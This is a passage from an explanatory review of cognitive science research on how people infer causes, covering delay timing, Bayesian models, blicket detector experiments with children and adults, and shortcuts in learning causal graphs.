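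Gong and colleagues describe two flaws in early experiments of this kind. People chose when to press, and they pressed less often when the delays were long, so they collected less evidence about slow causes. In some experiments, a press also had no visible effect if the result of an earlier press was still on its way, which made slow causes look less reliable than they were. Greville and Buehner avoided both problems in 2010 and still found that people gave lower ratings to slow causes.

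Greville and Buehner had also shown in 2007 that timing can change people's judgements even when the totals are identical. Their participants read about bacterial cultures, 40 that received a ray treatment and 40 that did not, and saw how many died on each of five days. In one kind of data set, 8 untreated cultures died every day, while 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0 treated cultures died on successive days. All 40 cultures in each group died, so delta-P was 0, but people judged the treatment harmful. When the order of the treated deaths was reversed, to 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, they judged it beneficial.

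People may have blamed the treatment for the deaths that came soon after it, but they may also have considered how long the cultures lived. Treated cultures lived two days on average in the first case and four in the second, while untreated ones lived three. A treatment that kills a culture a day early does harm even if the culture would have died anyway, so these judgements are sensible, and delta-P is the wrong measure for them.

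### Regular delays

Greville and Buehner (2010) imagined a driver who has heard that flashing the headlamps makes traffic lights change, as they do for emergency vehicles. The rumour begins to look true if the lights change about ten seconds after every flash, but not if they change sometimes at once and sometimes much later.

In one set of experiments, the delay between cause and effect averaged six seconds, but ranged from 4.5 to 7.5 seconds in one condition and from 3 to 9 in another. People gave higher causal ratings when the range was narrower. Doubling the learning time from two minutes to four did not remove the difference, so irregular delays did not just make people slower to reach the same conclusion.

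This result is hard to explain with theories in which every pairing of cause and effect strengthens an association, but by less when the delay is longer. Suppose the gain halves with every three seconds of delay. Two delays of six seconds add 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total. Delays of three and nine seconds add 0.5 and 0.125, or 0.625 in total. Shortening one delay adds more than lengthening the other by the same amount takes away, so irregular delays should produce the stronger association, but people preferred regular ones.

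One exception is a 2009 study by Young and Nguyen, cited in *Time in causal structure learning*, in which irregular delays raised people's judgements. Young and Nguyen attributed this to the occasional very short delay, which is consistent with the calculation above. In Krynski's experiments, participants watched explosions in an animated fishing pond and had to work out which fishermen were using explosive lures. They learned faster when the delay between a lure and its explosion varied less, but in one experiment, where they were trained first, irregular delays did not significantly impair their learning.

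The regularity of delays can also reveal how several events are connected. Suppose three lights always come on in the same order. The order and the correlations fit both a chain, in which each light triggers the next, and a fork, in which the first light triggers the other two. But suppose the second light's delay after the first has a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, and the third light's delay after its trigger has a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. In a chain, the gap between the second and third lights has a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, while the gap between the first and third has a standard deviation of 0.41 seconds, because it includes the variation of both links. In a fork, these two standard deviations are swapped.

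*Time in causal structure learning* reports two experiments on this problem. People watched 12 clips of each device and then divided 100 points between the chain and the fork. They could tell the two apart just from how much the gaps between events varied.

### Delays that suit the mechanism

People give up their preference for short delays when they know a cause needs time to work. Buehner and McGregor (2006), in *Temporal delays can facilitate causal attribution*, used a physical apparatus in which a ball had to roll to a switch to turn on a light. People who knew this more readily judged that inserting the ball had caused the light when the light came on after a few seconds than when it came on at once. Gong and colleagues cite similar findings with children aged four to seven.

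People also use their expectations about delay to decide which cases to compare. In a 2002 study by Hagmayer and Waldmann, people judged whether an intervention kept mosquitoes away from fields. When it was an insecticide, they compared fields with and without it, but when it was a newly planted flower bed, they looked at the mosquitoes in the following year, presumably because flowers take longer to affect insects. So people who expect the right delay can work out when to look for the effect.

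The same data can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the experiment has ended. In 2024 Gong and Bramley gave people records of bacterial cultures, most of which were still alive on the fifth day. For example, the deaths on successive days might be 0, 1, 1, 3 and 5 among the treated cultures and 1, 3, 2, 2 and 2 among the untreated ones, a total of ten deaths in each group. People who heard that the experiment was over tended to take rising deaths as a sign of benefit, as in the 2007 study. People who heard that it was still running tended to take them as a sign of harm, because a slow poison might only just have begun to work. Both interpretations were reasonable, since the best one depends on what would happen on the sixth day.

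### A model of events in continuous time

Krynski proposed in 2006 that people expect the delay between a cause and its effect to follow some probability distribution, and that they use Bayes' rule to decide whether the cause is real. Gong and colleagues developed this idea into a general model and compared the model with the results of earlier experiments.

The model begins with events that have no connection to the candidate cause. If they happen at random at a constant rate λ, the probability density of waiting a time t for the next one is

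λ e^(−λt)

When events occur at random at a constant average rate λ, the waits between them follow an *exponential distribution* with an average of 1/λ. This distribution is memoryless, so if a lamp flickers at random every 20 seconds on average, the expected wait for the next flicker is 20 seconds whether the last one came a moment ago or a minute ago. It is also 20 seconds after someone presses a button that isn't connected to the lamp.

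A real cause does make a difference, because it adds an effect after a delay of its own. The model describes this delay with a *gamma distribution*, whose density is

β^α t^(α−1) e^(−βt) / Γ(α)

The gamma distribution has mean α/β and variance α/β². The gamma function Γ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. When α is 1, the delay is as unpredictable as the wait for a random event. As α grows with the mean held fixed, the distribution narrows to a peak around the mean, which describes a cause that acts after a regular delay.

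The model then compares the probability of the observed times under two graphs, one with the causal link and one with only the background.

In the driver example, the lights change 5.5, 6 and 6.5 seconds after three separate flashes of the headlamps. Another driver gets delays of 1, 5 and 12 seconds. If flashing has no effect and the lights change at random, every 20 seconds on average, the probability density of three waits depends only on their total. That total is 18 seconds for both drivers, so chance explains the two sets equally well.

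To keep the calculation short, suppose both drivers know that a real effect would take six seconds on average, but not how much the delay would vary. They consider standard deviations of six, three and one seconds equally likely. The table shows how many times more probable the delays are under each standard deviation than under chance.

| Assumed standard deviation of the delay | 5.5, 6 and 6.5 seconds | 1, 5 and 12 seconds |
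|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 seconds | 43 | 0.93 |
| 1 second | 970 | almost 0 |
| Average | 340 | 1.8 |

The first driver should favour a link by 340 to 1 and the second by less than 2 to 1. The difference comes entirely from the regularity of the delays. A hypothesis that predicts delays close to six seconds assigns nearly all its probability to them, so delays near six seconds strongly support it and other delays count heavily against it. Both drivers gave all three degrees of regularity the same weight, so neither needed a prior belief that causes are regular.

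The full model treats the mean delay, the regularity, the strength of the cause and the background rate as unknown to the learner. It draws thousands of random combinations of these from broad priors and averages the results. It also allows some effects to come from the background and others from the cause.

Gong and colleagues handle this last problem in two ways. The event version adds up the probabilities of every way of assigning each effect to a particular cause or to the background. With one candidate cause that could have produced any of ten effects, there are 2^10, or 1,024, such assignments. This version also lowers the probability of a link when an expected effect fails to appear, unless the cause may have failed or the effect may still be on its way. The rate version treats each cause as raising the rate of effects for a while and adds the increase to the background rate, without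 assigning individual effects to causes. This is much as the noisy-OR rule combines separate causes. The rate version handles large numbers of events better, but it cannot use the knowledge that each cause produces exactly one effect.

### How well the model fits

Gong and colleagues tested the model on seven data sets from experiments published between 2006 and 2024. The table gives the correlations between the model's predictions and people's average judgements for six of them, with two rows for each experiment that had two conditions.

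| Experiment | Event version | Rate version |
|---|---|---|
| Device with causes and preventers, regular background | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| The same, irregular background | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Device that people operated themselves, without loops | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| The same, with loops | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Virus spreading between computers | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Chain or fork | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Bacterial cultures (2007) | not used | 0.94 |
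| Bacterial cultures, finished or unfinished (2024) | not used | 0.76 |

The seventh data set, on earthquakes, had no judgements for individual trials, so Gong and colleagues compared only the overall pattern, which matched.

One framework fits these very different tasks well, but some of the fits are easier to achieve than they look. The correlations include one adjustable number per data set, and without it the rank-order agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.97. For the bacteria, Gong and colleagues had to assume which delays people expected. They chose an average of three days if the experiment had finished and six if it had not. These values are plausible, but nobody measured them, so the objection that a Bayesian can choose a convenient prior applies here in a mild form.

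The virus experiment is a special case, because its participants trusted the order in which infections showed up despite a warning that it could mislead. To reproduce their answers, Gong and colleagues had to model a learner who ignores the warning. The good fit shows that people reasoned consistently once they trusted the timing, but not that they were right to trust it. (The condition-by-condition judgements in the original 2006 article were wrong, and Gong and colleagues used corrected ones.)

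People who operated a device themselves also identified fewer connections than the model did, and they did worse as the number of events increased. Devices with loops produce more events, which made the event version of the model more accurate but people less accurate. The rate version fitted people slightly better on these devices, which may mean that people stop tracking individual events when there are too many.

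In the chain-or-fork experiments, the event version of the model chose the chain too often. It favours shorter delays, and the chain implies a shorter delay because the second light is always closer in time to the third than the first light is. People were more willing to choose the fork, perhaps because they assumed that the researchers had included about as many forks as chains.

### When a preference for short delays is justified

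Suppose the first driver's delays double to 11, 12 and 13 seconds, and the driver doubles the mean and the standard deviations under consideration to match. The lights still change at random every 20 seconds. The odds in favour of a link fall from 340:1 to about 100:1. Longer delays are expected to vary more, so the causal hypothesis spreads its probability over a wider range and its advantage over chance shrinks.

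Now suppose that all the times for the second set of lights double, so that random changes come every 40 seconds. The odds return to exactly 340 to 1, because doubling every time is equivalent to measuring in units of two seconds instead of one. Gong and colleagues call this property *timescale invariance*, a term from research on animal learning.

A preference for short delays makes sense when fast and slow causes share a context, either because they compete to explain the same effect or because people observe them separately for the same length of time and with the same rate of background events. Most experiments are of the second kind, which could explain why contiguity seemed for so long to be a basic law of learning. When the context stretches in proportion to the delay, the preference should disappear.

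In a 2010 experiment by Lagnado and Speekenbrink, people watched three types of seismic wave and tried to find out which one caused earthquakes. Each type occurred ten times in a trial. The true cause produced an earthquake 80 percent of the time, after about three seconds in some trials and about six in others. Four more earthquakes happened at random. Trials with the longer delay lasted 318 seconds on average, compared with 169 for the shorter delay, so random earthquakes were less frequent when the delay was longer.

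In an experiment where people judged whether waves caused earthquakes, they rated slow causes about as highly as fast ones. They gave lower ratings when another wave had a 65 percent chance of coming between the cause and its earthquake than when the chance was 35 percent. In ordinary life, longer delays usually leave more time for other events to intervene, so people who seem less willing to infer a cause after a long delay may be reacting to the other possible causes.

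Two features of the design made this an imperfect test of timescale invariance. The delays varied by the same 0.1 seconds in both conditions, so the long delays were proportionally more regular. The model therefore slightly favoured the slow causes, but people did not clearly do so. Each person also saw both fast and slow trials, which gave the trials a shared context. These features would push judgements in opposite directions, so their effects may have cancelled out.

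Krynski explained the advantage of short delays differently, as a by-product of their usually lower variability. Gong and colleagues accept that this is part of the reason, but their model needs a prior assumption to express it. The model assumes that the standard deviation of a delay can be anything up to the mean, so slow causes can vary more in absolute terms than fast ones. This assumption is reasonable, but it is still a belief about time. The model therefore shows that people don't need to believe in advance that effects come quickly, but not that they can do without any prior beliefs about time.

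### Is it only memory?

The older explanation is that people have to hold a cause in working memory until the effect arrives. The longer they wait, the more likely they are to lose track of the cause, and the weaker their belief in the link. This account predicts that long delays should weaken that belief in any context.

Several results contradict that prediction. In 1966 John Garcia and colleagues made rats ill hours after they had eaten, and the rats still learned to avoid the food. In Gallistel and Shahan (2024), rats learned associations with delays of up to 16 minutes, provided the training was longer in proportion. This learning did not depend on any special link between food and illness. Memory also cannot explain why people rate the delayed light more highly when they know that a ball has to roll to the switch.

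The earthquake study is weaker evidence, because most people can remember a wave for six seconds. For longer delays, Gong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and Rottman, which tested people with delays of up to 21 hours over 16 days. People learned more slowly at first when the delays were long, but by the end they had learned the relation about equally well at every delay. A memory account would predict the slower start, and the later results suggest that enough experience can make up for it.

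People discover a delayed cause more easily if they have first watched the background events without it. This suggests that long delays make causes harder to discover partly because people credit the effect to something in the background. Watching the background first should also help an ideal learner, since it shows how often the effect happens without the cause, but it should do little for someone whose only problem is forgetting the cause.

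Memory probably still matters, but it limits how many events people can compare more than how long they can wait for one. The drop in accuracy on busy devices suggests this limit on comparison.

### Slow causes

Expecting short delays can mislead people when the true cause acts slowly and many other possible causes occur closer to the effect. Someone with food poisoning may suspect their last meal, although the illness can take days to appear. If it takes three days and the person eats three times a day, about nine meals could be the cause. The human form of mad cow disease can appear 15 years after someone eats infected beef, by which time they have eaten more than 16,000 other meals.

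An ideal learner could not identify the cause much better from one person's history, because too many candidates fit. But it would remain uncertain, whereas someone who trusts contiguity may settle on the last meal. The solution is to compare many people or to know something about how long the disease takes to develop.

Krynski's calculation about a snake bite shows how much causal judgement depends on knowing how long a cause takes to act. He assumed that paralysis occurs by chance about once in 10,000 years of life, and that the learner has no firm idea of how quickly venom works. Paralysis 90 seconds after a bite then favours a venomous snake by about 100 million to 1. Paralysis three years later still favours it by about 100 to 1, because chance paralysis is so rare. Most people would reject the second conclusion because they know that venom does not take years to act, but a learner without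 that knowledge would blame the snake.

Someone who believes a treatment takes months to work can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a long run of failures as too early to judge. Believing that the bacteria experiment was unfinished was enough to make an apparent benefit look like a harm.

### Hidden causes

Timing is least reliable as a guide to causation when something unseen causes both events. Suppose a hidden signal makes each of two bacteria flash about half a second later, with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. The flashes will be only about a tenth of a second apart on average, much closer to each other than to the signal, so a learner who looks for short delays will wrongly infer that one flash caused the other.

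Psychologists used 35-second videos of two flashing bacteria to test whether people make this mistake. Participants chose among five possibilities: the bacteria were unrelated, the first triggered the second, the second triggered the first, each triggered the other in a loop, or a hidden bacterium triggered both. Fifty people chose correctly 58 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But when the true answer was the hidden cause, they tended to choose the loop, possibly because they treated each pair of flashes as a separate episode. Sometimes the first bacterium flashed just before the second, and sometimes just after it. Someone who assumes that the earlier flash caused the later one in each episode will conclude that each bacterium triggers the other.

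In a second experiment, 200 people did the same task, each with one of four stories. People found the hidden cause more often when the flashes stood for two sleepers briefly waking up, perhaps because it is easy to imagine a noise that wakes them both. Knowing a plausible mechanism seems to have kept the delay from misleading them.

The ideal learner in this study could identify the hidden cause because the order of the flashes kept changing. A one-way link would have produced the same order every time. The order gives no such clue if the hidden cause always reaches one event first. Suppose two phones receive the same emergency alert, and the older one always rings half a second after the newer one. Because the delay is constant and about as long as one phone might take to trigger another, an ideal learner with no other knowledge would favour a direct link, and more alerts would strengthen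 that belief. Switching off the newer phone before the next alert would show that the older one rings without it.

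## Priors learned from earlier examples

People know from similar cases they have met or heard of that snake venom does not take years to act. Such experience gives them a prior for the next case, and a strong prior can let them settle a question after one or two trials. Psychologists often study this with machines that participants have never seen before, so that the researchers control most of what participants know about them.

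### The blicket detector

The best known of these machines is the *blicket detector*, a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts a blicket on it. People can't recognise a blicket by its appearance. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the detector in 2000, and Gopnik and colleagues used it again in their 2001 study of four-year-olds.

If a child sees blocks A and B light the box together, and then sees A light it alone, A must be a blicket, but B may or may not be. In 2004 Sobel and colleagues found that three- and four-year-olds often said that B was not. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain this, because it changes the strength only of cues that are present, and B was absent from the last trial. Later versions of the rule let absent cues lose strength too.

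Bayes' rule explains the answer if the child assumes that the box lights whenever at least one blicket is on it, and never otherwise. The child must also have some idea of how common blickets are. The table shows what to expect in 36 randomly chosen pairs of blocks.

| | One block in six is a blicket | Five blocks in six are blickets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B is a blicket | 25 | 1 |
| Only A | 5 | 5 |
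| Only B | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 1 | 25 |

When the two blocks light the box together, the child can cross out the pairs with no blicket. If blickets are rare, 11 pairs remain and B is a blicket in six of them, so its probability rises from 17 to 55 percent. When A lights the box alone, the child can also cross out the pairs in which only B is a blicket. B is a blicket in one of the six pairs left, so its probability returns to 17 percent. This happens because A would have lit the box without B, so the joint trial gives no evidence about B. If blickets are common, the probability goes from 83 percent to 86 and back to 83. In general, if a proportion ρ of blocks are blickets, the probability for B rises from ρ to 1/(2 − ρ) and then returns to ρ.

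In *Theory-Based Causal Inference*, Tenenbaum and Griffiths point out that a learner who thinks blickets are rare will favour explanations with fewer causes, without a separate rule favouring simplicity. They also note that standard causal discovery algorithms cannot reach the children's conclusion, because two trials are too few to test any conditional independence. Gopnik and colleagues had suggested adding many imaginary observations to the real ones, but Tenenbaum and Griffiths object that this would not explain why the trials the children actually saw justify their conclusion.

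### Learning how common causes are

Before the test, Sobel and colleagues also showed children 12 blocks, of which either two or ten lit the box. In both groups, nearly all the children then called A a blicket. Four-year-olds were unlikely to call B a blicket if blickets had been rare and likely to do so if they had been common, but three-year-olds did not seem to use this information.

Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues (2011), in *Bayes and blickets*, repeated the test with 60 students. The box was now a disguised coffee maker that supposedly detected "super lead" in pencils, and each student saw 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of 12 pencils set it off. After pencil A set it off alone, every student gave A the highest possible rating. Ratings of B returned to their starting level in every group except the one that had seen half the pencils work, where they fell below it. Some students in that group may have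 reasoned that if one of the two pencils was super, the other was not. The ratings correlated at 0.97 with the answers of an ideal learner whose prior was the proportion of pencils each group had seen set off the box.

The students may have used a simpler method, however. They could have deduced that A was super and, knowing nothing about B, rated it by the proportion of pencils that were super. Griffiths and colleagues therefore ran a test in which deduction was impossible. Twenty students learned that two pencils in twelve were super, then saw A and B set off the detector together, and then A and C together. The table compares their ratings with an ideal learner's probabilities, both on a scale from 0 to 10.

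| | Before the tests | After A with B | After A with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, students | 2.5 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| A, ideal learner | 1.7 | 5.5 | 8.8 |
| B, students | 2.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| B, ideal learner | 1.7 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

Like the ideal learner, the students lowered their rating of B after a trial without B, because the new trial made A the more likely explanation. They changed their ratings less than they should have at every step. Their ratings still had a correlation of 0.98 with the ideal learner's, because changing ratings too little does not by itself lower a correlation.

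Sixteen four-year-olds did a version of this task with blickets. They called A a blicket 87 percent of the time, B 63 percent and C 50 percent. After seeing two new blocks light the box together once, they called each one a blicket 87 percent of the time. An ideal learner who expected one blicket in six would give probabilities of 88 percent for A, 27 percent each for B and C, and 55 percent for each new block. The children had the order right but said "yes" too often, even though the experimenter had told them that most blocks were not blickets.

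### Learning how reliable the machine is

One flip of a switch is enough to convince most people that the switch controls a light, but a headache that fades after one pill is weak evidence that the pill worked. Griffiths and colleagues attribute the difference to what people already know about switches and drugs. Switches nearly always work and lights seldom come on by themselves, whereas drugs sometimes fail and headaches often go away without treatment.

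People can learn this kind of knowledge at the same time as they learn about particular objects. A learner with a blicket detector has questions at two levels. The lower level concerns which blocks are blickets, and the upper level concerns how the box works and how common blickets are. Psychologists call a belief at the upper level an *overhypothesis*, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Bayes' rule applies at both levels, and the likelihood of the data under an overhypothesis is an average over the lower-level possibilities:

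P(data | overhypothesis) = the sum of P(data | h, overhypothesis) × P(h | overhypothesis) over every lower-level hypothesis h

For example, one overhypothesis might be that the box never errs, and another that it gives the wrong response 10 percent of the time. A single block that lights the box and then fails to rules out the first overhypothesis, under which that result has a probability of 0. Evidence that the box never errs builds up slowly. If someone tries six blocks three times each and every block behaves consistently, the odds in favour of the first overhypothesis over the second rise by a factor of only about 6.6.

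Griffiths and colleagues showed 24 students six pencils, five of which were super. Half of the students saw the super pencils always work, and the other half saw most of them sometimes fail. All the students then saw the same tests of new pencils and rated how likely each pencil was to be super.

| What the students saw pencil B do | Rating after reliable pencils | Rating after unreliable pencils |
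|---|---|---|
| Fail once alone, then work twice together with A | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Fail once | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Fail three times | 0.2 | 0.9 |

This result supports the argument from scarce data, because people saw identical cases and differed only in what they had learned beforehand. However, the students did not fully believe their training. The unreliable super pencils had failed in six of 15 trials. If the students had expected that failure rate, they should have been about 67 percent sure that a pencil was super after one failure, but they were only 43 percent sure. The ideal learner matched their ratings when Griffiths and colleagues set the error rate at 10 percent. The students may have kept a general expectation that causes are strong despite the training.

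Twenty-four four-year-olds did the same task with blocks. When B failed alone and then lit the box with A, 8 percent of answers called B a blicket after reliable training and 79 percent after unreliable training. But when B only failed once, just 21 percent of answers called it a blicket even after unreliable training. An ideal learner would treat these cases almost alike, because A explains the joint successes. The children may have been swayed by seeing the box light up with B on it. They also did not clearly distinguish one failure from three.

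### Why general knowledge can come first

A learner can sometimes draw a general conclusion from particular cases while still uncertain about each one. Suppose someone tests ten pairs of new blocks on the blicket detector and three pairs light the box. If one block in six is a blicket, a pair should light the box 11 times in 36. If five in six are, it should do so 35 times in 36. The results therefore favour the lower rate over the higher one by about 190 million to 1. But the learner still can't tell which block was responsible in each of the three pairs that lit the box, and gives each block in those pairs only a 55 percent probability of being a blicket.

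Every pair is evidence about how common blickets are, whereas each block appears in just one trial. Learners also had only two general hypotheses to choose between. A learner who considered thousands of possible rules for the box would need far more data.

In 2011 Noah Goodman and colleagues simulated a learner who observed several separate causal systems and had to work out both the causal graph of each and the general principles of causation, such as what an intervention does. The learner often identified the principles before the graphs, an effect they named the *blessing of abstraction*. The simulation shows that such learning is possible, but it cannot show that children learn this way.

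### Machines that need two objects

Lucas (2010), in *Acquired Abstract knowledge in causal induction*, explains how much a learner gains from knowing how causes combine. Five possible causes, each present or absent, can form 32 combinations, which allow about 4.3 billion possible rules for when the effect occurs. A learner who makes no assumptions has to see all 32 combinations to identify the rule. If the learner knows that each cause either produces the effect alone or does nothing, five trials are enough.

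The assumption that each cause can produce an effect on its own fails for machines such as a microwave oven, which runs only if it is plugged in and someone presses the button. In *Learning the form of causal relationships using hierarchical bayesian models*, Lucas and Griffiths (2010) trained adults on a detector activated by certain blocks, called blickets. For one group, any single blicket could light the detector, and for the other, it took two blickets at once. Both groups then saw the same ambiguous trials with new blocks. The first group was more likely to pick out one block as the blicket, and the second group was more likely to pick out a pair.

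The training changes what a failure means. Suppose block D fails to light the box three times on its own, then lights it together with F. If one blicket is enough, D is not a blicket and F is. If the box needs two, no block could have lit it alone, so the three failures are no evidence against D, and both blocks must be blickets.

### Children against adults

Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, gave this problem to 74 children, most of them four or five years old, and 82 students. After training, participants saw that D alone failed to light the box three times and E alone failed once. Then D and F together lit it twice, and all three blocks together lit it once. The table shows the percentage of participants who called each block a blicket.

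| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, trained that one blicket is enough | 32 | 28 | 80 |
| Children, trained that the box needs two | 92 | 68 | 88 |
| Children, no training | 42 | 33 | 75 |
| Adults, trained that one blicket is enough | 11 | 11 | 82 |
| Adults, trained that the box needs two | 25 | 11 | 71 |

Children learned that the box needed two blickets, but most adults did not. When the experimenter asked participants to light the box after two-blicket training, 21 of 25 children used several blocks, while 18 of 28 adults used only one. The difference was therefore not just about the meaning of the word "blicket".

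Children without training answered much like those who had learned that one blicket was enough. Children therefore seem to share the adults' expectation but hold it less firmly. Suppose the training is 50 times more probable if the box needs two blickets than if one is enough but the box sometimes fails. A learner who began at 9 to 1 in favour of the single-blicket rule would end up 85 percent sure that the box needs two, while one who began at 999 to 1 would be only 5 percent sure.

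The adults may also have paid less attention. An experimenter tested the children one at a time, whereas the adults were students who earned course credit and wrote their answers in small groups. The adults' good results with the single-blicket machine don't rule this out, because people who ignored the training would have given the same answers. The children may have been too willing to call objects blickets, since 68 percent called E a blicket when the evidence left its status open.

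Lucas and colleagues say that whether children learn better than adults depends on what we want from a learner. Adults' firm expectations help them in familiar situations, while children's looser expectations help them with unusual machines.

### Sorting objects into kinds

Experience with earlier objects is more useful to a learner who knows which of them a new object resembles. In *Learning to Learn Causal Models*, Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2010) use the example of someone who learns that several drugs of one class cause headaches in certain patients, and can then predict how another drug in that class will affect a similar patient. Their model learns the groups and the strength of each group's effect at the same time.

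In one experiment, 24 people put identical-looking blocks into a machine. In one condition, some blocks never activated the machine and others activated it about half of the time. People expected a new block to work either very rarely or about half of the time. After seeing it work once, they thought it most likely worked about half of the time, although one success in one trial would on its own suggest a much higher rate. When the two kinds of block worked 10 and 90 percent of the time, people's predictions showed no sign that they had found two groups. In a later experiment with more evidence, people did form groups from causes that worked only some of the time.

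Learners also have to abandon their expectations when a new object doesn't fit them. Kemp and colleagues gave 16 people a new block that activated the machine in six of seven trials. People recognised its strength sooner when the earlier blocks had never worked than when they had worked 10 percent of the time. This is because even one activation is impossible for a block that never works, whereas a block that works 10 percent of the time occasionally produces one. If people had only learned to associate blocks with activations, they should have recognised the new block's strength sooner in the 10 percent condition, where the machine had activated more often.

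### Generalising from one example

Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2021), in *How Do People Generalize Causal Relations over Objects?*, showed 120 online workers a single event in which a "magic" stone touched an ordinary one and changed it. For example, a red square might touch a yellow circle, which turned into a yellow square. Many rules fit this event. Magic stones might make everything square, pass on their own shape, or pass on their shape only if they are red. Participants then predicted what would happen to 15 new pairs of stones, choosing from nine results each time.

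People who had seen the same event made similar predictions, with agreement of 0.80 on an index where 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.90 when the ordinary stone had taken on a feature of the magic stone and 0.70 when it had acquired a feature that neither stone had before. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a prior that favours short rules and applying the same rule to similar objects. People also based the rules more on the features of the magic stone than on those of the stone it changed. The experiment had no right or wrong predictions, so the agreement shows that people share a prior but not that the prior is a good one.

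The order of the questions also mattered. Agreement was 0.83 when the questions began with pairs similar to the example and 0.77 when they began with very different ones. The order would not affect a learner who judged every new pair against the example alone. Zhao and colleagues propose that people assign each new pair to a group, decide on a rule for the group and then keep using it. People may therefore treat their own earlier guesses almost as if they were data.

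Jiang and Lucas (2022), in *Actively learning to learn causal relationships*, propose a model in which people choose tests partly to learn the general form of a causal system, because this will make later tests more informative.

### What must be innate

Learning a prior from earlier examples itself requires a prior, so the first one cannot have been learned. The dispute is therefore about how much is innate and how specific it is.

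Nativists point to how early some causal knowledge appears. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, infants can detect how objects move and collide, and how people's actions relate to their goals. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants also seem to understand that two objects cannot be in the same place at once. The blessing of abstraction makes early appearance weaker evidence that knowledge is innate, since general knowledge may appear early because it is quick to learn. Goodman and colleagues found that simple perceptual cues helped their simulated learner discover the principles of causation. They suggested that evolution may have provided such cues and a powerful way of learning instead of the idea of causation itself.

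Kemp and colleagues argue that much causal knowledge has to be learned because causal systems keep changing. Nobody is born with expectations about mobile phones, but someone who has used several can quickly learn to use a new one. However, the researchers build a good deal of knowledge into their own model, which starts with information about which objects and events matter, what causal question to ask, and the need to look for groups. Some of this might come from earlier learning, but the model does not show how.

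Griffiths and Tenenbaum expect that, in almost all cases, people learn the theories they bring to causal problems from experience. The two-blicket experiment partly supports this view. Lucas suggests that adults' strong preference for single causes may come from long experience. The children without training already had a weaker form of this preference, but by the age of four they also had plenty of experience. The brain also changes with age, and Lucas and colleagues mention that young brains may be more flexible because they have less top-down control. To separate the effects of experience from those of age, researchers would need to compare people of the same age who have lived with different kinds of machines.

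## Errors that come from limited computation

People can start with a sensible prior and still go wrong because they skip part of the calculation. More data can help distinguish such a shortcut from a wrong prior. A prior's influence usually fades as cases accumulate, but a shortcut that ignores part of the data gives the same wrong answer after a thousand cases as after ten, and the person may become more confident in it.

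### Judging one link at a time

Fernbach and Sloman proposed in 2009 that people learn a causal graph by *local computation*, judging each pair of variables separately and ignoring the rest. Suppose that switching on X causes Y 80 percent of the time, Y causes Z 80 percent of the time, and neither Y nor Z has any other cause. If someone switches on X ten times, Y and Z will typically both come on in six trials, Y alone in two, and neither in two. Someone who looks only at X and Z sees Z come on in six of the ten trials and never when X is off, so they draw an arrow from X to Z, even though X affects Z only through Y.

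People who add an arrow from X to Z are right that X makes Z happen, but an arrow in a causal graph means that X affects Z by some route other than Y. If X also caused Z directly 80 percent of the time, Z would probably have come on in each of the four trials where it stayed off. Each of those four trials is five times as probable without the extra arrow, while each of the six successes is slightly less probable. Together the ten trials favour the plain chain by about 210 to 1. With more trials, the ideal learner becomes surer that the arrow is absent, while someone who looks only at X and Z becomes surer that it is there.

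The shortcut saves a lot of work. Davis, Bramley and Rehder (2020), in *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, studied systems of three variables in which any variable could raise or lower any other. Such a system has 729 possible graphs, but a person who judges one link at a time makes only six judgements, each with three possible answers. According to Davis and colleagues, people in earlier experiments kept adding the false arrow even when researchers paid them for accuracy, gave them feedback and showed them examples.

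### The Neurath's ship algorithm

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, plank by plank. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, by Neil Bramley and colleagues, turned this comparison into an algorithm for learning causal graphs:

1. The learner holds one graph at a time, not a probability for every possible graph.
2. When new evidence arrives, the learner picks one pair of variables and considers an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow. All the other arrows stay as they are.
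3. The learner compares how well the three resulting graphs explain the recent evidence and tends to choose the best.
4. The learner may repeat this for a few more pairs, then keeps the resulting graph until more evidence arrives.
5. Older evidence fades from memory and influences the learner only through the graph that it helped to build.

Unlike local computation, this algorithm takes the rest of the graph into account, so it can avoid the false arrow. Whether it does depends on the order in which the learner examines the links. A learner who has already drawn the arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z will see that they explain the ten trials, and will leave out the arrow from X to Z. But a learner who considers X and Z before drawing an arrow from Y to Z will add the false arrow. Later tests on Y will reveal that Y causes Z, but if the learner has forgotten the ten trials by then, the recent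 evidence will give no reason to remove the false arrow.

Two findings support the algorithm, though neither is decisive. People changed their graphs less than an ideal learner would, but a strong prior can also make people slow to change their minds. Davis and colleagues report that people tended to choose tests that could settle a single link or confirm the graph they already favoured, although other tests would have narrowed down the possibilities faster. People may choose simple tests because the results are easier to read. Davis and colleagues did not include the algorithm among the models they compared, so their results support the general idea that people learn locally but do not favour this version of it.

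### Sliders that keep moving

Most experiments divide a causal system into separate trials, but economies, bodies and friendships change all the time. Davis and colleagues imitated such a system with three sliders that could move between −100 and 100. Ten times a second, each slider moved by

0.1 × (pull of its causes − its own value) + random noise

The causes pull a variable toward the sum of their current values, with the sign reversed for any cause that has an inverse effect. If X causes Y and someone holds X at 100, Y covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each step and reaches about 65 after one second. If Y also causes Z, Z has reached only about 26 by then, whereas it would have reached at least 65 if X caused it directly. People could tell from this lag that the effect is indirect, but the lag is easy to miss because the noise typically moves a slider by about 11 points in either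 direction.

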